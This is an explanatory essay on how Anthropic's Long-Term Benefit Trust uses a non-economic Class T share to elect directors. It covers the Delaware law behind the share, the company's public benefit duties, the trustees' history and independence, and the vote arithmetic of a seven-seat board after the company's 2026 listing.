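# Governing AI developers through trusts that hold special shares

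## How can a share with no economic value control a company?

Some companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence let a body with no financial stake choose some or most of their directors. The leading case is Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models. In 2023 Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the trust), designed for five trustees, and created a special class of stock, Class T, that only the trust holds. The arrangement remained in place after Anthropic listed its ordinary shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed with the US securities regulator before the sale, Class T stock carries no economic rights, so its holder receives no dividends and no part of the price if somebody buys the company. The holder nonetheless elects and removes a majority of the board.

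In Delaware, where Anthropic and most large listed US companies are incorporated, a share's claim on profits and its vote are separate rights, and a company can issue shares that carry one without the other.

### Boards, votes and classes of stock

Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, a corporation's board runs it or oversees the people who do, unless the statute or the company's charter (the certificate of incorporation it files with the state) provides otherwise. Unless the charter or bylaws set different numbers, a valid meeting requires a majority of all the directors, and a decision requires a majority of those present. Some major transactions also need the stockholders' consent, according to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, and directors owe the corporation and its stockholders duties of loyalty and care.

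Stockholders have no right to manage the business from day to day, and the law text on Open Casebook describes even their oversight rights as attenuated. However, directors answer to stockholders, who can elect, remove and sue them, as Anthropic described when it announced the trust in 2023. Companies also often pay directors in stock, so directors gain or lose money with the share price. By default, holders of a majority of the shares entitled to vote can remove any director, with or without cause, though there are exceptions for staggered boards and for one unusual voting system. So in a company with a single class of stock, whoever buys more than half of it can usually replace the board.

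Under the Delaware Code's *§ 151. Classes and series of stock; redemption; rights*, a corporation may issue several classes of stock, each with full, limited or no voting power, plus any special rights the charter states. Section 141(d) allows the charter to give the holders of one class the right to elect one or more directors. If it does, section 141(k) gives only that class a vote on removing those directors without cause. The removal rule matters about as much as the election rule, because the right to elect a director would give the class little control if other stockholders could remove that director at will.

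A company's charter can assign board seats to a class of stock regardless of how much money that class invested. In a hypothetical company with five directors, a million ordinary shares and one special share, the charter might let the special share elect three directors and the ordinary shares two. An investor who bought all million ordinary shares would be entitled to all future profit but would elect only two directors, leaving control of the board to the holder of the special share, who would receive nothing if the company were sold.

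Section 141(d) also allows a charter to give some directors more votes than others, so a majority of seats is not always a majority of votes. Under section 151, a charter may make the powers of a class depend on outside events. This suits a share whose powers grow over time, as those of the Class T stock did before the listing, when the trust's seats phased in as time passed and the company raised money. John Morley, a Yale law professor, and two partners at the law firm Wilson Sonsini, who together advised Anthropic on the design, wrote in 2023 that the stock then carried a very small financial claim (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*).

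### From the trustees to the chief executive

The trust influences Anthropic through people, as it did before the listing. The trustees decide how to vote the Class T share, which elects the Class T directors. Those directors and the rest of the board choose and supervise the chief executive, and can dismiss him. The chief executive directs everyone else.

The trust has to act through the board and cannot replace the chief executive itself, as a dispute at a much smaller company shows. John Gorman, the majority stockholder of Westech Capital, changed its bylaws so that stockholders could remove officers. He then dismissed the chief executive, Gary Salamone, and gave himself the job. In July 2015 the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's business court, struck down the bylaw and held that the dismissal had no effect. According to *Gorman v. Salamone* (2015), a summary by the law firm Richards,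 Layton & Finger, the court objected that the bylaw required the board to carry out any such removal immediately, which could force directors to violate their duties. A majority stockholder who wants a different chief executive must instead elect a majority of the board and let it choose the officers, as Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Invalidates Attempt of Majority Stockholder to Appoint Officers* (2015) explains.

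Gorman's mistake was partly to use a bylaw instead of the charter. A charter can expressly reserve the removal of officers to stockholders, according to Hodgson Russ' *Gorman v. Salamone*, another law firm's note on the case. Anthropic could therefore, in principle, have given the Class T stock the power to dismiss the chief executive, but it seems to have chosen not to. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, an article on the prospectus, found only the power to elect and remove Class T directors.

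Suppose the trustees came to believe, after the listing, that management was about to release a dangerous model. They could press their view on the Class T directors, but those directors owe their duties to the corporation and its stockholders and would have to reach their own judgment. The trustees could not order the chief executive to stop, and holding the share would not give them a vote at board meetings. They could replace directors who disagreed with them, but the new directors would then need to inform themselves, meet and vote. This is a real power in a dispute that lasts months, but it may come too late in one that lasts days, unless the sitting directors act differently because they know the trustees can remove them.

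Control through a bare majority of board seats can also be fragile, because it requires every director in that majority to attend and agree. In the invented company with five directors, the special share elects three, who can outvote the other two. If one of the three is absent, the vote ties at two to two and the motion fails. If one of the three votes with the other two, it fails three to two.

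In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it did not expect the trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. It expected the trust to attend mainly to long-range matters, such as whether the company's leaders have reason to evaluate future models carefully for catastrophic risks. This seems unchanged since the listing. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, which draws on the revised prospectus of November 2026, describes a trust that holds one Class T share and does not manage daily operations. Even so, the trust's hold over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, according to *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report in The Standard. In such a company, a single holder or group has more than half the votes for directors, and the company may skip some of the exchange's governance requirements.

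### The public benefit corporation

Who picks the directors would matter less if the law specified exactly what they must aim for. It comes fairly close for an ordinary Delaware corporation. Directors must try to maximise the company's long-term value for its stockholders, and they may consider other people's interests only as a means to that end. The Court of Chancery restated this rule in *Drakes Landing* on 29 July 2026. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, by two Delaware lawyers (Greco and Guarnera, 2026), describes the case.

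Anthropic is a different kind of company, a public benefit corporation, and was one both before and after the listing. Delaware created the form in 2013. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, such a company still exists to make a profit, but its charter must name at least one specific public benefit, and its directors must balance three things:

- the financial interests of the stockholders;
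- the best interests of the people whom the company's conduct materially affects;
- the public benefit named in the charter.

The company must also give its stockholders, at least every two years, a statement of the board's goals and standards for the public benefit, with facts about how far it has met them. CNA's *Explainer-What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* (2026) notes that no law requires an independent audit of that statement. Public benefit corporations are still rare on the stock market, though the insurer Lemonade and the eyewear maker Warby Parker are examples. OpenAI's operating company is also a public benefit corporation.

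Anthropic has changed its stated benefit once. Its 2021 charter committed it to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later charters up to 2024 replaced this with "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity". The programmer Simon Willison compared the two versions in a blog post (Willison (2026)), using copies that Zach Stein-Perlman had obtained from the state of Delaware. The charter of 7 May 2026, the year of the listing, kept the newer wording, and the prospectus gives the same purpose in slightly different words. The newer wording probably makes it a little easier for directors to defend giving up revenue now for safety later, though neither version sets a standard for measuring the company.

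The balancing duty does change what directors may do. *Drakes Landing* concerned MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that ran short of cash in early 2025. A committee of independent directors accepted financing from two existing lenders on terms that let the lenders raise their holding of the common stock from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued, relying on the rule that directors who sell control of an ordinary company must seek the best price for its stockholders. The court dismissed the claim, holding that this rule does not bind the directors of a public benefit corporation because a duty to pursue price alone would contradict the duty to balance. It did not have to decide whether the committee had balanced the interests well, because the plaintiffs challenged only the search for better offers and not the committee's treatment of the other two interests.

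Courts may seldom go much further than that. Under section 365(b) of the statute, a director satisfies the duty if the decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment" would approve. A very wide range of decisions can meet this test. For example, a board could lawfully delay a profitable model for six months of extra safety testing or release it at once. Under the same section, the public's interest in the stated benefit does not create any duty to members of the public.

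How a company balances the three interests therefore depends mostly on who its directors are. In a public benefit corporation with no special share, the stockholders choose the directors, even though their own interest is one of the three. Anthropic gave this as its reason for going further than the legal form. It wrote in 2023 that public benefit status makes it "legally permissible" for directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them accountable to anyone other than stockholders. The statute goes further and commands directors to balance the interests, but section 365(b) probably makes the difference small in practice. Stockholder control does not always work against the public benefit. Some stockholders care about the mission, and Anthropic maintained in 2023 that the public benefit and commercial success do not conflict in most everyday decisions. It created what it called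 "a different kind of stockholder" for the rarer cases where they do.

### A trust with no beneficiaries

Somebody has to own the special share, and an ordinary owner would have its own financial interests. Anthropic addressed this with a purpose trust. In an ordinary trust, trustees legally own property but must use it for the good of named people, the beneficiaries, who can take them to court if they do not. A purpose trust has trustees and property but no beneficiaries. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 3556 Trust for other noncharitable purposes* (2020), a trust for a declared purpose is valid as long as the purpose is not impossible to attain, even if nobody can identify a person who benefits.

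Anthropic's trust holds the Class T share as its property, and the trust's purpose matches the company's own. The trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic responsibly balances its stockholders' returns against its stated public benefit and the interests of the people its conduct affects. Morley and colleagues wrote in 2023 that an administrative trustee, a Delaware trust institution with narrow powers, serves alongside the voting trustees to keep the trust under Delaware law and the jurisdiction of Delaware's courts.

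A purpose trust has no beneficiaries, and "humanity" cannot sue a trustee, so somebody else must hold the trustees to their task. When Delaware revised its trust law in August 2025, it named this person the "enforcer" and applied many of the existing rules for trustees to the role, according to Morris Nichols' *Delaware Trust Act 2025 Legislative Update* (2025). Before the listing, the enforcers at Anthropic were the company itself and groups of stockholders that had held enough stock for long enough.

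The trust's share resembles several older devices. A nonprofit parent, a charity or similar organisation that controls a company, often has a financial stake in it and usually has its own programmes to fund, whereas the trust's one share pays nothing. A golden share, which governments have often kept when privatising a national company, typically lets its holder veto particular acts such as a foreign takeover, while the Class T share mainly lets the trust appoint directors. Founder super-voting stock gives a company's founders extra votes on matters that all stockholders decide, and Anthropic has had a version of this since its listing. Its seven co-founders jointly control one Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the general vote and, like the Class T share, has no economic rights. But each co-founder also held more than 240 million ordinary shares at the end of September 2026, counting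 certain stock options. Anthropic stated that year that the trustees hold no equity in the company and take no share of its profits.

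## Why did Anthropic create the trust, and who are its trustees?

Anthropic's main argument for the trust, made in its 2023 announcement, started from externalities, the costs and benefits that a transaction imposes on people outside it. A polluting factory is the standard example, and Anthropic added banks, whose failures can spread through the financial system, and weapons makers. Customers, workers and suppliers can negotiate with a company, so the terms they accept should roughly reflect what the deal costs them, but the general public has no contract to negotiate. Anthropic argued that the larger a company's externalities, the less well ordinary stockholder control will serve the public.

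Anthropic thought the externalities of AI might be larger than any before. It listed national security risks, economic disruption and "fundamental threats to humanity", along with great benefits to health and safety. Regulation is the usual remedy for externalities, but the company wrote that AI was advancing too quickly for laws and social norms to have caught up. Morley and colleagues, the lawyers who advised on the design, gave the same reason. The trust was therefore partly a substitute for outside rules that did not yet exist, and the case for it depends somewhat on how long those rules remain absent.

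### The conflict the designers foresaw

According to Morley and colleagues, Anthropic's founders believed that profit and safety go together, because the company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. Anthropic wrote that effective safety research requires building the most capable models, and that commercial success helps pay for them.

The trust's designers expected trouble in rare, extreme cases, much of it over when to release a model. In TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* (May 2024), Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, explained that a company gains from every extra month it has the best model on the market, while its safety researchers become more confident in a model the longer they test it. He called these interests "at least theoretically in tension" and said Anthropic did not want anyone to force it into launching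 a model it was unsure about.

Suppose two more months of testing would remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that harms millions of people. Stockholders would bear the cost of the delay in lost sales but little of the harm from an accident, because they can lose no more than the value of their shares and most of the victims would own none. Stockholders who cared only about money could therefore prefer an early release even if the delay would benefit everyone together far more than it cost. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, made a related point about the listed company in Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, saying the real test will come when the public benefit becomes expensive.

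A holder with no money at stake loses no money from the delay. Requiring trustees to have no financial stake rules out investors, as well as the founders, whose holdings are very large. But such trustees also lose no money if they damage the company, so an investor might reasonably worry about letting them choose most of the board. The 2023 design partly addressed that worry with a stockholder override, which let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was working out the structure, stressed stability in TheWrap's December 2023 article *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. "They don't want their company to fall apart," she said.

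### From a committee to a share

Anthropic wrote an early version of the trust, called the "Long-Term Benefit Committee," into the documents for its 2021 Series A funding round. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and in the meantime the company looked for candidates and had outside lawyers check the structure for weaknesses. Besides Morley and the two Wilson Sonsini partners, Noah Feldman and Seth Berman of Harvard Law School and the firm Ethical Compass Advisors worked on the structure.

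When its Series C funding round closed, Anthropic amended its charter to create the Class T stock. At the same time, it created a board seat for a director whom Series C and later investors would elect. This gave investors who accepted that the trust would eventually choose most of the board a director of their own.

Anthropic created its trust before the best-known crisis at OpenAI, whose board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, only for him to return five days later. The title of the TIME article suggests that Anthropic had learned from OpenAI. Anthropic's seven co-founders had all worked there, so earlier experience may well have influenced them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told TIME that watching the crisis made him feel his own company's structure "was the right approach".

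Anthropic called the trust an experiment and wrote that it was "not yet ready to hold this out as an example to emulate". Morley and colleagues called it a modest experiment. The designers wanted an arrangement that would be hard to undo when the stakes were high, but they expected to get some of it wrong on the first attempt, so they phased in the trust's power over several years and made the stockholder override harder to use as that power grew. They also started slowly because they guessed that a young company runs best when few people have a say, and that an older one with more effect on society needs more checks. The experiment is a loose one, because the 2023 announcement does not specify what result would count as failure.

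### How trustees get and keep their seats

Anthropic chose the first five trustees. The company says its board selected them after a year of searching and interviewing for people with strong character and a deep understanding of AI's risks and benefits. TIME reported that the company's executives chose them. Trustees elect all later trustees, an arrangement that Morley and colleagues compared to a hospital board whose members appoint their successors. Terms last one year so that trustees frequently reconsider each other's membership.

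Before making an appointment, the trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views. According to the lawyers, this duty does not give the company a veto. The consultation does seem to happen in practice. When Richard Fontaine, who runs a Washington think tank, became a trustee, he mentioned his conversations with "Dario, Daniela, and the LTBT team" in a statement that Anthropic published. Daniela Amodei is the company's president, and LTBT is its abbreviation for the trust.

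These rules all date from before the listing and have probably carried over. In July 2026, four months before its shares began trading, Anthropic repeated that existing trustees select new ones in consultation with the company. It also said that trustees hold no equity, take no share of profits, and are paid "only for their time and service". Head Topics reported that, under the listing filings, the trustees vote the Class T share as a unit and cannot sell it. The prospectus describes the trust as "intended to operate as an independent body of financially disinterested trustees". This states an aim, though "intended" is probably ordinary legal caution.

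The detailed rules have been much harder to find. Zach Stein-Perlman, who obtained Anthropic's charters from Delaware, complained about this in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024). On 22 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal still described the provisions governing the trust as undisclosed, in an article that Bilanz published in German as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). Four days later Anthropic filed its public prospectus, where it describes in the opening pages what the Class T share can do in the listed company.

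Anthropic's announcements about the trustees, all from before the listing, leave several questions open:

- how much the trustees earn, and who sets the amount;
- how many votes it takes to elect or remove a trustee;
- whether there is a limit on reappointment;
- whether a trustee must wait before taking a job at Anthropic.

Payment "only for their time and service" could be modest or large, and the amount matters. A modest fee would hardly influence a former head of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, but a large one, which a trustee could lose at the end of any one-year term, might make someone reluctant to fall out with colleagues or with the company.

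### Nine trustees in three years

Nine people have served on the trust.

| Trustee | Position on joining | Time on the trust |
|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Chief executive, Clinton Health Access Initiative | Since 2023 |
| Jason Matheny | Chief executive, RAND Corporation, a policy research institute | 2023 to December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | Founder, Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation | 2023 to spring 2024 |
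| Kanika Bahl | Chief executive, Evidence Action, a development nonprofit | 2023 to January 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Interim chief executive, Effective Ventures US, a charity | 2023 to January 2026 |
| Richard Fontaine | Chief executive, Center for a New American Security | Since June 2025 |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | President, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | January to August 2026 |
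| Ben Bernanke | Distinguished Fellow, Brookings Institution | Since July 2026 |
| Christopher Stubbs | Professor of physics and astronomy, Harvard University | Since October 2026 |

Christiano resigned before he took a job at the US government's new AI Safety Institute in April 2024, and his seat was still empty in late May. Fontaine had made his career in national security, with posts at the National Security Council, in the State Department and in Congress. Anthropic (2026) announced on 21 January that Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, had joined and that Bahl and Robinson had finished their terms. Bernanke led the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014, through the 2008 financial crisis, and later won a Nobel Prize for his research on banks and crises.

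Stubbs was on one of the teams that discovered that the universe's expansion is accelerating. He was also Harvard's dean of science from 2018 to 2024, and he advises the US government on defence and technology through JASON, a group of scientists. His appointment on 21 October 2026 left one seat empty, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic does not appear to have announced anyone for that seat by early December, so the trust seems to have had four members when the company went public.

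The trust has been short of members for most of its existence. After Bahl and Robinson left in January 2026, only Shah, Fontaine and Cuéllar remained. Bernanke's arrival in July brought the number to four, Cuéllar's departure in August reduced it to three, and Stubbs's arrival brought it back to four. If the trustees decide by simple majority, which the announcements do not specify, two people could have decided who held the trust's board seats for much of 2026. Few of the trustees have served for long. Shah is the only one left of the first five, and two of the current four joined in the five months before the listing. Shah and Fontaine also run organisations of their own, which makes them less dependent on Anthropic's pay but presumably limits their time for the trust.

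### Independence on the record

There seems to be no public evidence that any trustee has held Anthropic shares while serving. Trustees' other ties to the company raise harder questions, and Cuéllar's case is the most serious. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that he had stepped down from the trust to become its first chief global affairs officer, in charge of policy and government relations. He had been a trustee for less than seven months, but it was an important period for the trust. In April Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority of the board, and in July he was one of only three sitting trustees when the trust added Bernanke.

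Trustees choose directors, who supervise management. A trustee who hopes for an executive job, which may pay a lot, therefore has a reason to please management. The published rules do not cover this, because they define a financial interest as equity or a share of profits. The announcement of Cuéllar's move does not give the date when he and the company began discussing the job, or mention a waiting period or any decisions from which he withdrew.

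None of this shows that he did anything improper. He left the trust to take the job, and he had long experience of AI policy, including as co-leader of California's working group on frontier AI models. Few people have that background, and a company with growing government business would want to hire someone who does. But future trustees now know that they could make the same move. Governments often make officials wait before joining companies they have regulated, and a similar rule for trustees would remove most of the problem. If Anthropic already has such a rule, it should publish it.

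Stubbs's ties are much weaker. As senior adviser on generative AI to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, he helped its members get access to several companies' models, including Claude. It is somewhat reassuring that he was acting for the buyer. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) notes that the faculty's dean had announced Stubbs's departure from that role less than three weeks before he joined the trust. He remains on the faculty's committee on generative AI, but should probably stay out of Harvard's decisions about Anthropic now that he helps oversee the company. When the Crimson's reporters asked him for comment, he referred them to Anthropic. He may have done so out of courtesy on his first day, but a member of an independent body could have answered for himself.

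The trustees also advise the people they are supposed to check. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that Bernanke would contribute his insight to its economic research, and that the trustees advise its leadership on critical decisions. Morley and colleagues presented this closeness as deliberate, saying the design aimed at "a close working relationship" alongside a degree of independence. Trustees who work with management learn things an outsider would miss, but they may also find it harder to vote against people they have been helping.

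### The move away from AI safety

Christiano was the trustee whose work was most clearly about AI safety, and the trust has not replaced him with anyone similar. Stein-Perlman counted two AI safety experts among the earlier trustees (presumably Christiano and Matheny) and was concerned that the trust might not have replaced them with others from the field. He was also unhappy that the trust was choosing directors from outside AI safety. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, raised a similar concern in 2026, when the trustees were Shah, Fontaine and Bernanke. He thought they covered foreign policy and economic disruption well but had less expertise in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) and in the risk of losing control of such systems, though he noted that Bernanke had endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the danger that superhuman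 AI would kill everyone.

Stubbs's arrival has not satisfied the critics. A week later the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, wrote that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". He seems to be right. The prospectus lists AI safety first among the trustees' intended fields of expertise, followed by national security, public policy and social enterprise, yet none of the four trustees at the time of the listing had made a career in AI safety. Stubbs comes closest, as a scientist who uses AI in his research every day and has written about whether others can reproduce results obtained with its help.

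Anthropic has defended its mix of trustees at each appointment, usually by arguing that advanced AI will affect health, international security and society as a whole, so the trust needs people who understand those things. In January 2026 Shah added that AI was becoming a decisive factor in competition between states, and in July Daniela Amodei said that Bernanke's judgement would help the company anticipate the effects on workers and economies. I think a better argument is that the trustees' main power is to choose people, and a former central banker has had more practice at judging senior executives, and at resisting pressure, than most alignment researchers.

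The newer trustees' distance from the founders also counts in their favour. AI safety is a small field in which many people know each other. TheWrap pointed out in 2023 that Christiano and Robinson both had connections to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and to which Anthropic's leaders were also close. A trust full of AI safety researchers would probably include friends and former colleagues of the people it was supposed to check.

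Even so, trustees who only choose people still need to know when to replace them. If management reports that a new model has passed its safety tests, the trustees do not have to rerun the tests, but at least one of them should be able to notice that the report leaves out an important one, or at least know whom to ask. Directors with the right background could make up for a lack of expertise among the trustees, which is why Stein-Perlman's complaint about the board also matters. The trustees could meet much of the criticism, and keep most of the benefits of the present mix, by appointing a specialist in loss of control to the empty seat on the five-member trust.

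## How does the trust elect and remove directors?

The trustees fill board seats by voting the Class T stock, and the number of seats they can fill has changed several times. When Anthropic set up the trust in 2023, the board had five seats and the trust could elect one director. Morley and colleagues wrote that the number would rise to two and then to three, a majority, as time passed or as the company reached fundraising milestones. Anthropic wrote in its 2023 announcement, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, that the trust would elect a majority within four years "in any event".

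### From one seat of five to four of seven

Under the charter in force before the listing, the trust could take the last of these steps, electing a third director, from the "Final Phase-In Date". This was 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion in total, whichever came first.

The funding test was presumably a rough measure of the stakes, since a company that has raised $6 billion can train much larger models than one that has raised a few hundred million. Its weak point was that the eight months began only when the board made its finding, and the trust had not yet chosen most of that board. The fixed date in 2027 limited the delay that reluctant directors could have caused.

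They don't seem to have delayed the trust's majority for long. Anthropic does not appear to have published when the trust gained the right to choose a majority of directors, but the evidence suggests roughly the second half of 2024. TheWrap put the company's fundraising at $7 billion in December 2023, though part of that was probably money that investors had promised but not yet paid. In *The Time article is materially wrong about a bunch of stuff*, an online discussion from 2025, one participant understood that the trust had been able to choose a majority for almost a year. If that is right, the trust gained this right more than two years before the deadline.

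The trust appointed its first director, Jay Kreps, the chief executive of the software company Confluent, at the end of May 2024, at least half a year after it gained the right to do so. On 28 May 2025 it appointed its second, Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, who had also served on the boards of Facebook and Microsoft. According to Anthropic, Buddy Shah, the trust's chair, cited Hastings's leadership experience, his philanthropy and his commitment to dealing with AI's effects on society. Hastings had recently given $50 million to Bowdoin College for research on AI and humanity.

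Hastings took the last of the five seats. The other directors were Kreps, Dario and Daniela Amodei, and the investor Yasmin Razavi, according to 王, in *Netflix創辦人Reed Hastings加入AI新創Anthropic董事會*, a report for a Taiwanese financial news site. The trust apparently had the right to elect three of the five directors and had chosen two. Because no seat was empty, it would probably have had to replace one of the Amodeis or Razavi to elect a third, unless the board grew.

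The board grew to seven in early 2026, when Chris Liddell, who had worked in the Trump White House, joined on 13 February and Vas Narasimhan, a physician who runs the drug company Novartis, joined on 14 April. Anthropic announced that Narasimhan's appointment had given trust-appointed directors a majority. The larger board let the trust reach the four seats needed for a majority without displacing anyone. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous blogger, the charter as it stood six weeks before the listing had common stockholders elect two directors, preferred stockholders (investors from the private funding rounds) elect one, and the trust elect four.

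Anthropic did not make clear who the fourth trust appointee was. It had publicly credited the trust with appointing Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan, as R&D World's *Anthropic’s oversight trust just hit majority control* (2026) pointed out, but it did not say who had chosen Liddell when it announced his appointment. loops inferred by elimination that the trust had. Kingston at first thought so too, but then decided that Anthropic was more likely counting Daniela Amodei. In that case, the trust's majority would have depended on a co-founder who is also the chief executive's sister. Liddell seems more likely, because the charter gave common stockholders two seats and the two Amodeis are the obvious people to hold them.

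One participant in the 2025 discussion wrote that the trust had no due date and that it was fine to take a few months to find the right person. Another replied that the gaps between gaining a seat and filling it had been much longer than that. This critic called the delay "somewhat concerning" and also worried that neither the trust nor the board had any outside expertise on AI safety. The first participant's argument more or less justifies the wait for Kreps, but it doesn't really justify the trust's apparent failure to use the majority for well over a year. The trustees may have been content with the existing board, as the critic allowed, but they do not appear to have explained this publicly.

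### An empty seat

Directors chosen by the trust held a majority for 38 days, until Kreps resigned on 22 May 2026, presumably because of a conflict of interest, according to loops. Six directors remained, of whom the trust had probably chosen three. His seat was still empty on 7 October, and Anthropic does not seem to have announced a successor by early December. If nobody has filled it, those 38 days are the only time in the trust's three-year history that directors it chose have outnumbered the others.

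The trust was short of trustees for much of this time, which may explain part of the delay. The listing may explain more of it, since the rules for at least one of the trust's seats were about to change. Even so, the trustees had good reason to hurry, because filling this seat would raise the trust's share of the board from half to a majority.

There is no public record of the trust removing a director, though it has had the power to do so since 2023. Kreps left of his own accord, as far as anyone has reported. The remaining directors hold important posts. When the company filed its prospectus in October 2026, Hastings was the lead independent director, and Liddell and Narasimhan made up the board's safety and risk committee, according to The Standard.

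### The seventh seat since the listing

Since the listing, the trust has "generally" had the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the authorised seats, according to the cover of Anthropic's prospectus. Authorised seats include empty ones, so the trust can hold this majority even if it chose only half of the sitting directors. "Generally" allows for exceptions, and press accounts differ on whether there is one.

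On the day of the listing, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* that the trust appoints and removes four of the seven directors, and that the founders' votes control the election of the other three. An Associated Press story from the same month, published in La Nación as *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, gave a more complicated account. It reported that the trust elects three directors outright and that other stockholders, among whom the founders have a majority of the votes, elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but the board's nominating committee must consent to that person's appointment or removal.

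The two versions conflict less than they seem to. There must be at least four Class T directors, because three of seven would not be a majority of the authorised seats. The seventh director must therefore be a Class T director, as Stokel-Walker's count implies. But the trust controls only three of the four seats by itself and shares control of the fourth with the committee. This reading also explains the word "generally". The prospectus cover does not describe the consent rule, so that detail depends on the Associated Press report. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus published after the listing, also says that the share is generally used to elect or remove these directors.

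The nominating committee can refuse the trust's fourth director. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but Anthropic has used its exemption as a controlled company to put co-founder Daniela Amodei on the committee, according to The Standard. The Associated Press reported that the founders are expected to control the committee. Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because of the trust's power over the board, so that power allows a founder to sit on the committee.

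How firmly the founders control the committee depends on its size, who picks its members, and other details that the press accounts leave out. Boards normally choose their own committees, so a board majority could replace this one unless the charter fixes its membership. But the trust's side would need a fourth vote, which the committee can withhold.

The consent rule may not be entirely new. The pre-listing charter referred to a separate, non-public voting agreement that the trust was party to, and loops thought it might require the trust to appoint directors in certain ways. The trust may therefore have had less freedom to fill its four seats than that charter suggested. If the consent rule now applies to the seat that Kreps left, the committee has a say in who succeeds him.

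The rules will change again if the founders' Class F share lapses. The trust would keep its appointment rights, according to Libnanews, but the board would divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. Under Delaware's default rule, stockholders can remove directors from a staggered board only for cause, such as serious misconduct. The trust could then dismiss a director over a disagreement only if the charter still gave the Class T share that power.

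### Counting the votes

The table shows how the seventh seat affects the vote count. It assumes that each director has one vote, that Delaware's default rules apply (at least four of the seven must attend, and a motion needs a majority of those present), and that the trust's directors vote together. The last assumption favours the trust, since each director has to reach an independent judgement.

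| Situation on the board | For a motion the trust's directors support | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven seats filled | 4 | 3 | Passes |
| The seventh director joins the stockholders' directors | 3 | 4 | Fails |
| One of the trust's four directors is absent | 3 | 3 | Fails |
| One trust seat is vacant | 3 | 3 | Fails |
| The committee refuses the seventh nominee | 3 | 3 | Fails |
| One of the stockholders' seats is vacant | 4 | 2 | Passes |

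A seat stays vacant when the committee refuses a nominee, and it could stay vacant for a long time if the committee kept refusing. The trust would still formally control a majority of the authorised seats, but it could not pass a motion that the other three directors opposed.

A tied board favours whoever can act without its approval, which in a running company is mostly the chief executive. If management needs the board's approval for a large data-centre contract, the trust's three directors can block it by voting no. But if management already has the authority to release a model, the trust's directors need a majority to stop it, and the release goes ahead if the vote is three to three.

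It is unclear who has that authority at Anthropic. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit requirement that such decisions go to the board. If management can decide alone, the trust's directors would have to win a vote to take the decision away from it.

Before the listing, the chief executive could break a tied board vote if he was also a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter, according to loops. In effect, this gave Dario Amodei a second vote whenever the board split evenly. The trust had the right to elect a majority of the board, but after Kreps resigned, and for as long as the seat stayed empty, the three directors elected by stockholders could pass an ordinary motion over the objections of all three directors chosen by the trust.

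It is unclear whether the tie-break survived the listing. The prospectus cover does not mention it. The Associated Press described the seventh director's vote as "potentially tie-breaking", which may suggest that this director now has the tie-breaking role, but the phrase could equally describe the seventh vote on a board otherwise split three to three.

Whether the chief executive can break ties affects how the two sides would bargain over the seventh seat. Without a tie-break, if the founders refused the trust's nominee, the tied board could not approve anything that the trust's directors opposed, including budgets, share issues and acquisitions. Both sides would therefore have a reason to agree on someone. If the chief executive still breaks ties, the founders could refuse every nominee and still win ordinary votes. The trust would then have no leverage beyond the appeal of its nominee.

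### What replacing the chief executive would take

The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive itself, so the trustees would have to work through the board. Under the rules in force since the listing, the process would go roughly as follows.

1. The trustees agree among themselves that the chief executive should go. With four members, as at the listing, they could split two against two.
2. They put their case to the Class T directors. If all four of those directors agree, the board can dismiss the chief executive at a single meeting by four votes to three, and the trustees do not have to remove anyone.
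3. If some of the three directors whom the trust elects outright disagree, the trustees can vote the Class T share to remove them and elect others. They must first find people who are willing to join the board of one of the world's most valuable companies in the middle of a fight over its leadership.
4. The seventh director must also agree. If that person sides with the chief executive, the trustees cannot remove them without the nominating committee's consent. If the seat is empty, they need the same consent to fill it.
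5. The new directors study the question and the board votes. If the motion passes, the board must also appoint a successor, probably an interim one at first.

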